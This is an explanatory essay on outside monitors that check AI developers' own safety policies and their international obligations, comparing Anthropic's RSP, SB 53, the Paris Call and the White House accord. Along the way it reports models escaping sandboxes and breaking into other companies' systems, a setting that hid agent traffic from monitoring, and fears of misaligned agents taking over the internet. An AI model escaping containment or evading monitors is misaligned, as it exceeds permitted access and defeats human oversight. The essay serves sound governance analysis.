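# Outside monitors that check an AI developer's own safety commitments and its international obligations

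## What it means for one monitor to hold two mandates

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are called frontier developers, or developers for short, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A developer makes some safety commitments to itself, in its own policies, which it can rewrite. It has other obligations to outsiders, under laws, international pledges and perhaps one day treaties. An external monitor is a body outside the company with a continuing right to look inside it and judge whether it complies. Nobody has yet given one monitor the job of checking both sets of obligations at an AI developer. Some proposals come close, and they can be compared with older arrangements in banking and nuclear power.

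### Why a developer's own word falls short

Most of a developer's promises to itself are in its safety framework, a published policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. California now requires developers to publish such a document, and New York will do the same in 2027 (Sofi, 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*), but the company still writes the text.

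A company that writes its own rules can also loosen them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy bound it to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a set level of capability. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced that commitment with non-binding public goals. Sofi quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning is respectable, but it also means that a company will keep such a promise only about as long as competition allows.

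The evidence a developer offers for its own judgments can be thin even when the company reports it honestly. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the ceiling on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They may well have been right, but a reader outside the company had little means of checking.

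A developer does not always know what has happened on its own machines. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic afterwards disclosed three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that incidents of this sort at Anthropic at first went undetected. How a company describes such incidents is also a concern. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi reproduces a critic's list of complaints. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents reflected a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

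None of this proves bad faith, and developers often disclose embarrassing things in their risk reports. But the commercial stakes are very large. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not really dispute the point. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

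Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds a more practical reason for giving outsiders access. The company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An outsider who sees the material in confidence can at least tell the public which claims it supports.

### The two mandates

The internal mandate is the authority to check whether a developer keeps the safety commitments it set for itself. A monitor with this mandate compares the developer's practice with the developer's own framework.

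The international mandate is the authority to check whether a developer meets its obligations to outsiders under cross-border pledges, agreements or treaties, and under the laws that implement them. Governments at least partly set these obligations, and the developer cannot change them alone.

A monitor acting under a statute may be carrying out either mandate. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The auditor's work falls mostly under the internal mandate, because the developer drafts the framework and the statute does not implement an international agreement. A law that a country passed to implement a treaty limit on AI training would fall under the international mandate, even if the same inspectors enforced it.

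For now, a monitor would have almost no international obligations to check. Sofi gives the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states and an inspection system backed by international law. The organisation has studied how AI could make it easier to design harmful chemicals, and it wants AI companies to engage with it, but it cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its model tests for review. Anthropic has advertised for a chemical weapons specialist, and OpenAI has reportedly done the same. In Sofi's view, these specialists do much the same work as a treaty's verification officers, except that they answer to a board and a chief executive in a competitive market.

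### Monitors, testers, auditors, regulators and inspectors

Several other kinds of body examine companies, and they are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who appoints each body, what standard it applies, what it is allowed to see, and what follows from its findings.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it measures against | What it may see | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External monitor | At present the developer, by contract; a law or an agreement could do so instead | The commitments its mandate covers | Live systems, staff and records, on a continuing basis | A judgment on compliance, and a route to someone with power to act |
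| One-off model tester | Usually the developer, for one model or release | The tester's own measures of dangerous abilities | A version of the model, usually from a distance | A report that the developer may act on or ignore |
| Financial-style auditor | The company, often because a law requires an audit | A fixed written standard | Records and staff relevant to the period under audit | A formal opinion for outsiders to rely on |
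| Regulator | The state | Binding law | Whatever the law lets it demand | Orders and penalties |
| Board committee | The company, under its own rules | Company policy and the board's duties | What management supplies or the committee demands | Instructions to management, where it has the power to give them |
| Treaty inspectorate | The states that join the treaty | What each state has declared and promised | Agreed places, under agreed conditions | A report to governments, which decide what to do |

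Most outside work on AI so far belongs in the second row. Evaluators have typically tested a version of a model through an API, the remote interface that outside programmers use. This can reveal what the model can do, but very little about how the company runs it. During a trial inside Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting made the company's software mislabel traffic from its internal AI agents, so that its monitoring would probably miss them. A tester with only API access would have had almost no chance of finding this flaw, which METR described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure (cited in Charnock and colleagues).

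Reviewing a company's document gives an even narrower view. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for minor changes and redacted nothing. The reviewers could judge only whether the written case was coherent, because they could not inspect the systems it described.

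A financial-style audit is closer to monitoring because it recurs and follows a written standard. But an auditor under the Illinois law comes only once a year, while a developer keeps retraining its models and giving them new tools and permissions. A safeguard that worked at the last audit may therefore not cover the system in use today.

The line between monitor and regulator is blurred. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant. These examiners and inspectors are monitors backed by a regulator's powers. An AI evaluator with a desk at Anthropic is also a monitor but lacks those powers.

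Charnock and colleagues treat two board-level bodies, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as places to escalate concerns that management has failed to resolve. Such a body can be useful to a monitor, but it is part of the company's own structure and cannot replace an outside check.

A treaty inspectorate differs most from other monitors because it deals with a state. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, visit agreed "strategic points" within facilities that the state has declared. The state may send representatives with them and must consent to each inspector, in part to protect industrial secrets. A monitor with both mandates would have to apply some version of these diplomatic arrangements to a private company's laboratory, while also checking the company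 against its own policies.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), the head of an AI developer, makes the clearest current case for letting one kind of monitor serve both purposes. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the field had been moving drastically faster since about that summer. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, which made him fear that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

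His remedy has three steps, which need not come in order. First, every developer hosts a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with ongoing access close to an employee's. The team verifies that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess both the models and how they are trained. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.

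The second step is for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Part of this is legally difficult and needs government help; the plan includes a waiver from antitrust law, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

In the third, global step, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, starting with narrow ones. The Indian Express lists a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a duty to test powerful models before release. It also lists a more ambitious possibility, an agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify.

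A claim about evidence links the steps. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any pacing commitments, which are promises to limit how fast a company advances AI capabilities, and he cites the bank supervisors as precedent. Suppose several developers agree to restrict how much of their research they hand over to AI. Outsiders could not check whether they complied, but an evaluator who already reads a company's internal logs to see whether it obeys its own framework could use the same logs to check the restriction too.

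Charnock and colleagues reach a similar view from the evaluators' side. They list further tasks for embedded teams, including checking that a company's decisions match its published framework, that it meets its regulatory duties, and that it keeps to future pacing commitments, such as limits on computing power or on the use of AI to speed up AI development. The evidence for each of these is inside the company. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a domestic version, in which the government sets a ceiling on risk (for example, less than 1% existential risk per month) and relies on third-party assessors to enforce it.

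The argument for access seems right but incomplete. Satellites can count missiles, which is why the arms-control treaties that Amodei takes as a model could cap them. But as The New Indian Express objects, a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. That is a good reason to put people inside, but they would still need to know what to measure, and nobody has yet found a way to measure the speed of self-improvement. Cotra (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: developers do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature.

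Who chooses a monitor may also affect whom its findings convince. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* shows that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A report from a team picked by an American company might reassure American readers but do little to convince Beijing.

Steps two and three remain proposals, and the first official reactions were hostile. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook". There has been some movement since then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomes a new incident-reporting hotline between Washington and Beijing and a White House accord that favours outside evaluators. Amodei also proposes legislation that would include both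 embedded evaluators and speed limits.

The evaluators now at work all operate under the internal mandate, and no government has asked any of them to check an international obligation. METR's team at Anthropic assesses the company's models, safety practices and risk management, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as saying that the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. One of the four is the safety lab Apollo Research, whose *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims.

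### An invented case

No real monitor holds both mandates, so this section uses an imaginary example. Calder is a developer whose safety framework bars staff from using a new model inside the company until the model has passed a set of security tests. In these tests, hired outside attackers must fail to steal the model, and the model must fail to break out of its sandbox. No law requires this rule, and Calder's board can change it.

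Calder's premises and staff are subject to the law of one country, its host state. That country has joined an international agreement with two relevant terms. One caps the computation a developer may use on any single training run. The other requires developers to report serious incidents to the member states' shared office within 72 hours. The host state has passed a law that binds Calder to both.

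A single monitor checks both the framework and the agreement. Its staff have desks at Calder and can read the company's computing records, test results and incident logs. The two jobs usually overlap. The records that show when a training run ended, and so when the security tests were due, also show how much computation the run used.

One night, a model halfway through its security tests gets out of the sandbox and reaches another company's servers. Under Calder's framework, the model has failed and Calder's staff may not use it. The agreement also requires Calder to file a report within 72 hours. The next morning, the monitor's staff find the evidence for both the failure and the reportable incident in the same log.

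## Which commitments a monitor can check

Calder's monitor has an easy job because both invented rules are precise. Real developers have made many looser promises. Some are so loose that a monitor who could read all of a company's files still could not tell whether the company had kept them.

A checkable commitment has five parts: a named actor, an act that leaves a trace, a threshold for when the duty applies or how much is enough, a deadline, and a rule on who may change the text. Calder's duty to report incidents has all five. If a serious incident occurs, Calder must file a report with the shared office within 72 hours, and only the member states can amend the agreement. Someone would still have to define "serious" before a monitor could apply the threshold.

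### Two real clauses

Anthropic promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. A Risk Report is the company's public account of the dangers its models pose and its reasons for going ahead anyway. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is in charge of carrying out the policy.

The international example is the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that governments and companies signed on November 9, 2026, at a meeting convened by French President Emmanuel Macron. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models promise in the declaration to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems.

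| Part | Anthropic's promise of Risk Reports | Paris Call pledge on outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Named actor | Anthropic | Developers of advanced models that signed |
| Observable act | Publishing a report online | Helping experts to evaluate, which could mean remote access or a desk in the office |
| Threshold | All publicly deployed models, plus internal ones that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than those already covered | None for which models, how much access, or who is qualified |
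| Deadline | Six months at most between reports | None |
| Rule on changes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None reported |

Anyone can tell whether Anthropic's report is late. It is harder to check whether the report must cover a particular internal model, because that depends on what the company itself has determined about the model. Only a monitor inside the company could check whether anyone made that determination and what evidence they had.

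A monitor can check almost nothing in the Paris pledge. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the text promises outside testing only "where appropriate". *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) adds that the French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions. A developer could let one academic test one old model for an afternoon and claim to have complied, and a monitor could not use the pledge's wording to contradict it.

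A clause that includes a number can still be hard to check. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and one way to cross it is "dramatic acceleration", which the company defines as double the earlier rate of progress. Gains multiply, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of about 81 times. To count as dramatic acceleration, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling relative to both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling.

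In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

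Everyone reached the same answer, but the clause did not require it. METR's range was too wide to settle the question, and what a company expects depends on what its managers believe. If Anthropic had denied having that expectation, a monitor could have done little except look for internal forecasts that contradicted the denial.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause, which a monitor could test. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safety and security measures each would require. A monitor could at least ask whether a model had reached a level and whether the matching measures were in place.

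Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations mostly call for "a strong argument" that a given danger is under control, and Anthropic does not commit to following them if its rivals don't. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the non-binding goals that replaced the promise to pause, and Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on them.

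The firmest commitments left in Anthropic's policy are about procedure. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, update its board every quarter on reports of possible breaches, and commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. A monitor could check all of these quickly. Procedural compliance has become easier to check, but a monitor would now have more trouble checking whether Anthropic is limiting the danger. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which is a little unfair to the procedural clauses but about right for the safeguards.

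Some promises to delay remain in an appendix, and they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions match theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. A monitor working only at Anthropic would also lack that information, but one with access to several developers might have it.

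### What developers owe to outsiders

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Publication was easy to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that have published frameworks. A monitor has to check the promise about intolerable risk against the company's own framework, because the company chooses the thresholds and can weaken its Seoul commitment by loosening them.

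Besides outside evaluation, the Paris Call includes promises by developers to report publicly on their systems' known risks, set up ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight, according to ABC Color. The signatories also agreed to put the non-sensitive results of evaluations into a shared public repository, in standard formats, and to improve early warning of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Some of these promises could become checkable with little extra drafting. For instance, a monitor could watch a developer test its shutdown mechanism, and once the repository exists, anyone will be able to see if an entry is missing. Governments are responsible for other promises, such as secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, so a monitor at a company has no reason to check those. The Next Web does not list the United States,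 China, Google or Meta among the signatories.

The incident hotline that the United States and China set up in September 2026 connects the two governments. A monitor inside a company has nothing to check until one of them requires developers to report incidents, defines what counts as an incident, and sets a deadline for reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes much closer to passing the test. It is a state law that implements no treaty, but it does make developers answerable to an outside body. Under its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and review it at least once a year. It must publish a report on each new model by the day it deploys the model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office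 of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that these heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and that developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework.

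Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments and no standard for how good those commitments must be. A company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would have no duty under SB 53 itself to reduce it. The reply is that the duty to "comply with" a framework has force if the framework contains a promise to act. But the company writes the framework, so it decides how much the law requires of it.

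### Changing the rule before the breach

A company that writes its own standard can change it before anyone records a breach. This amendment problem can arise even when the company acts in good faith.

In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days after a three-month limit. Tests in one domain also had not aimed at the safety margin that its policy specified. The new policy extended the limit to six months and replaced the margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and it had a sensible reason for the longer interval, since rushed tests tend to be worse. But the public learned of the missed deadline only from the same update that extended the limit.

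A second case is harder to settle. Anthropic's 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promised definition was missing. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that it had defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level.

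According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic decided to drop the promise about such evaluations on March 31, 2025, some weeks before the release. On May 14, days before the release, the company also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop, arguing that the models' capabilities did not warrant protection against them. A monitor would find a breach of the old promise under the 2023 text, but not under the text in force on release day.

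Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that nobody was misled about the company's power to amend its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Zvi replies that people still relied on the promises when making important decisions. Both are right, and they disagree mostly about what the word "commitment" had led people to expect.

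Some amendments make a policy stricter. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and one of them gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Freezing the text would block changes like that as well as changes that weaken the policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments across the industry had weakened without clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is adapting a commitment or retreating from it.

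SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change to its safety framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its framework by the day it takes effect. Both rules create a record, but neither imposes a waiting period, so a company can loosen a commitment and rely on the looser version the same day. A monitor can partly address this by keeping dated copies and judging each act against the text in force when it happened. It should also report, as a separate finding, any loosening that comes shortly before an act the older text would have forbidden.

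### Two frameworks in one company

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. In December it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as its framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

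Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety policy, described the new document as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company). According to Zvi's summary of the exchange, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 does require a framework to describe how the developer manages risks from internal use, but a company can satisfy that requirement without making any commitment that it could break.

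OpenAI has since made a similar arrangement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, and exists alongside the older Preparedness Framework. The two may define catastrophic risk differently. The newer document's definition includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its procedures cover models that OpenAI has released, but cover those it uses internally only "in some cases".

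There are reasonable arguments for keeping a company's voluntary safety policy separate from its legally enforceable commitments. If every ambitious sentence could bring a fine, lawyers would advise the company to write fewer of them, and a voluntary policy lets it aim higher. The drawback is that the public may read the more ambitious voluntary policy, which the state does not enforce.

A monitor should therefore apply both texts and give a separate verdict on each, because a combined verdict would hide whether the company had broken the law or fallen short of a higher standard it set itself. The compliance document is the right standard for judging whether the company obeyed SB 53, and the voluntary policy is the right one for the internal mandate. Checking only the compliance document would let the company choose the easier standard. Strict checking of the voluntary policy could still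 tempt a company to trim it, which is a reason to publish every deletion.

### What public documents can show

Two studies have scored companies without inside access. One of them, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined whether 16 companies had acted on the eight commitments they had signed up to, which the White House first secured in 2023. The researchers turned 30 excerpts from the text of the commitments into yes-or-no indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 if the researchers did not find sufficient evidence.

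The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had about five months to produce evidence. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Wang and colleagues note that companies had agreed to publish proof only for the commitment on public reporting, and that a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Some of the companies scored on weight security mostly do not develop models. High scores also need care because they depend on what companies say about themselves. The study is better evidence that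 the White House did not ask for proof than that any particular company broke its commitments.

Stelling and colleagues graded the promises in the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young industry, but it is hard to excuse scores below 54% on those grounds, because some company has already adopted each of the practices needed to reach that score.

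Their findings on wording matter most to a monitor. Most of the frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps like pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. In both cases, a monitor would have no threshold to apply. The grades measure only whether a commitment is on paper, so a company could score well and still ignore its own document. Anthropic's grade, from December 2025, also predates version 3.

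### From text to verdict

A compliance review compares a company's conduct with its promises. The reviewer first settles which version of the text and which period to review, then breaks each clause into questions with definite answers, much as Wang and colleagues did. For each question, the reviewer decides which records would show that the company had complied and which would show that it had not. The reviewer collects evidence only after these steps, because a reviewer who starts with whatever the company offers will tend to ask questions that can be answered with that material. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before the reviewer reaches a finding.

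A monitor needs at least three possible findings for each commitment: kept, broken and undetermined. Without the third, it would have to report a commitment as kept or broken even when it lacked the evidence to tell. Some commitments can also be met in more than one way. For example, Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with the precautions in its Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures. A reviewer who found a changed safeguard would therefore have to check whether Anthropic had disclosed the change before calling it a breach.

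Commitments are also difficult to check when they need interpretation. Anthropic's policy assigns judgment calls about its meaning to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. A reviewer who accepted every such call would only be checking whether the company followed its own interpretation. A better practice is to record both the company's interpretation and the reviewer's, and to state whether the verdict depends on which is right.

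Anthropic's yearly compliance review covers procedure, not substantive outcomes. A Risk Report that appeared on time with all the required contents could pass even if its estimate of the danger was badly wrong. A separate external review covers the report's reasoning, but it is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies judge whether the redactions are significant. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's November announcement does not settle whether a model qualifies, because it relied on expectations about future models, while the clause concerns a model covered by the report. A reviewer would have to ask whether the model qualifies before starting work.

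Calder's framework bars staff from using a model until it has passed its security tests. Suppose the logs show that an engineer's automated assistant ran on a new model an hour after the model escaped from its sandbox. The framework does not define use by staff, so the monitor has to decide whether it includes an assistant's work. If the board amends the rule the next morning to exempt assistants, the monitor still applies the wording that was in force when the assistant ran, and records the amendment next to its finding.

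## Where a monitor's authority comes from

Suppose Calder's managers resent the finding about the engineer's assistant and ask the monitor's staff to hand in their passes. Whether the staff have to leave depends on who gave them the right to be there.

A monitor's authority can come from five sources. The company can grant it by contract, or write it into its charter, the founding document that divides power among shareholders, directors and other bodies. The company can accept a monitor in a settlement with a public authority, or a court can order it to. A legislature can require monitoring by statute. States can also agree on monitoring in a treaty, but each state then has to write the terms into its own law, because a private company is not a party to the treaty.

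| Source | Who can grant it | Who can withdraw it | Power to compel evidence | Mandate it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company | The company, by ending the contract or letting it lapse | Only what the contract promises | Either or both, while the company consents |
| Charter | The company's founders or shareholders | Shareholders, by whatever majority the charter sets | Over management, within the charter's terms | Mainly the internal mandate |
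| Settlement or court order | A public authority and the company together, or a court | The court or the authority; many orders also expire | Yes, within the order's terms | Whatever the legal case concerned, usually the company's own conduct |
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature, a higher legislature, or a court that strikes the law down | Yes, if the statute provides for it | Either or both |
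| Treaty carried into national law | The member states, then the host state's legislature | The host state, by repealing its law or leaving the treaty | Yes, as far as the national law allows | The international mandate, and the internal one only if the law adds it |

### Contracts and the White House accord

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies agreed to have them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such agreements settle access, security rules, and the evaluators' independence and legal protection before work starts. They also propose that the developer give evaluators any further information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must tell them. But evaluators who are refused have few options. They can sue for breach of contract, go to arbitration if the contract provides for it, or resign.

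A contract can name any standard, so it can authorize a monitor to check a developer's own safety commitments or its international obligations. Calder could hire a monitor to check its training runs against an international cap years before any law required the check. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company that plans to exceed a limit has little reason to sign. A long notice period would make the contract harder to end, though the company would have to agree to that too.

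In September 2026 the US government persuaded most of the leading American developers to promise outside checks. On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

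The two-page accord commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
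4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The third layer gives the auditor the narrow job of assessing whether controls "are operating as intended", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could approve a weak control that works as designed.

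The accord also lets the companies choose their auditors and methods. Business Standard points out that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, which had formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are also to announce by then how they will put the technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls must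 follow by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

The order of these deadlines is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would naturally check it against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing an engagement letter.

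An auditor hired under the accord gets all of its authority from a contract with the company. Its mandate is also essentially internal, because each company writes the controls and only one government is involved. The accord does make it more embarrassing for a company to have no auditor, and it may lead to a law.

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that says the testing scheme must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, and adds that binding rules would have to come from Congress.

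### Charters, undertakings and court orders

A charter is harder to change than a contract, because managers usually cannot amend it alone. It can also give a body power over management. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a director inspect company records for purposes related to the job, and the director can go to court if management refuses. An outside monitor is not a director, so it would have only the access that the charter specified.

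Shareholders can take away a monitor's authority when it comes from the company's charter. Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large majorities of its shareholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' agreement. A provision like this is reasonable, since trustees can also use their powers badly. But shareholders stand to gain if the company moves faster, so it is doubtful that they would protect a monitor that might slow it down.

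OpenAI's 2025 commitments to two state attorneys general are part charter and part something closer to a settlement. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general in the United States oversee charitable assets. It therefore had to satisfy Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, before it could restructure its business as a for-profit public benefit corporation. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed to a memorandum of understanding. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions.

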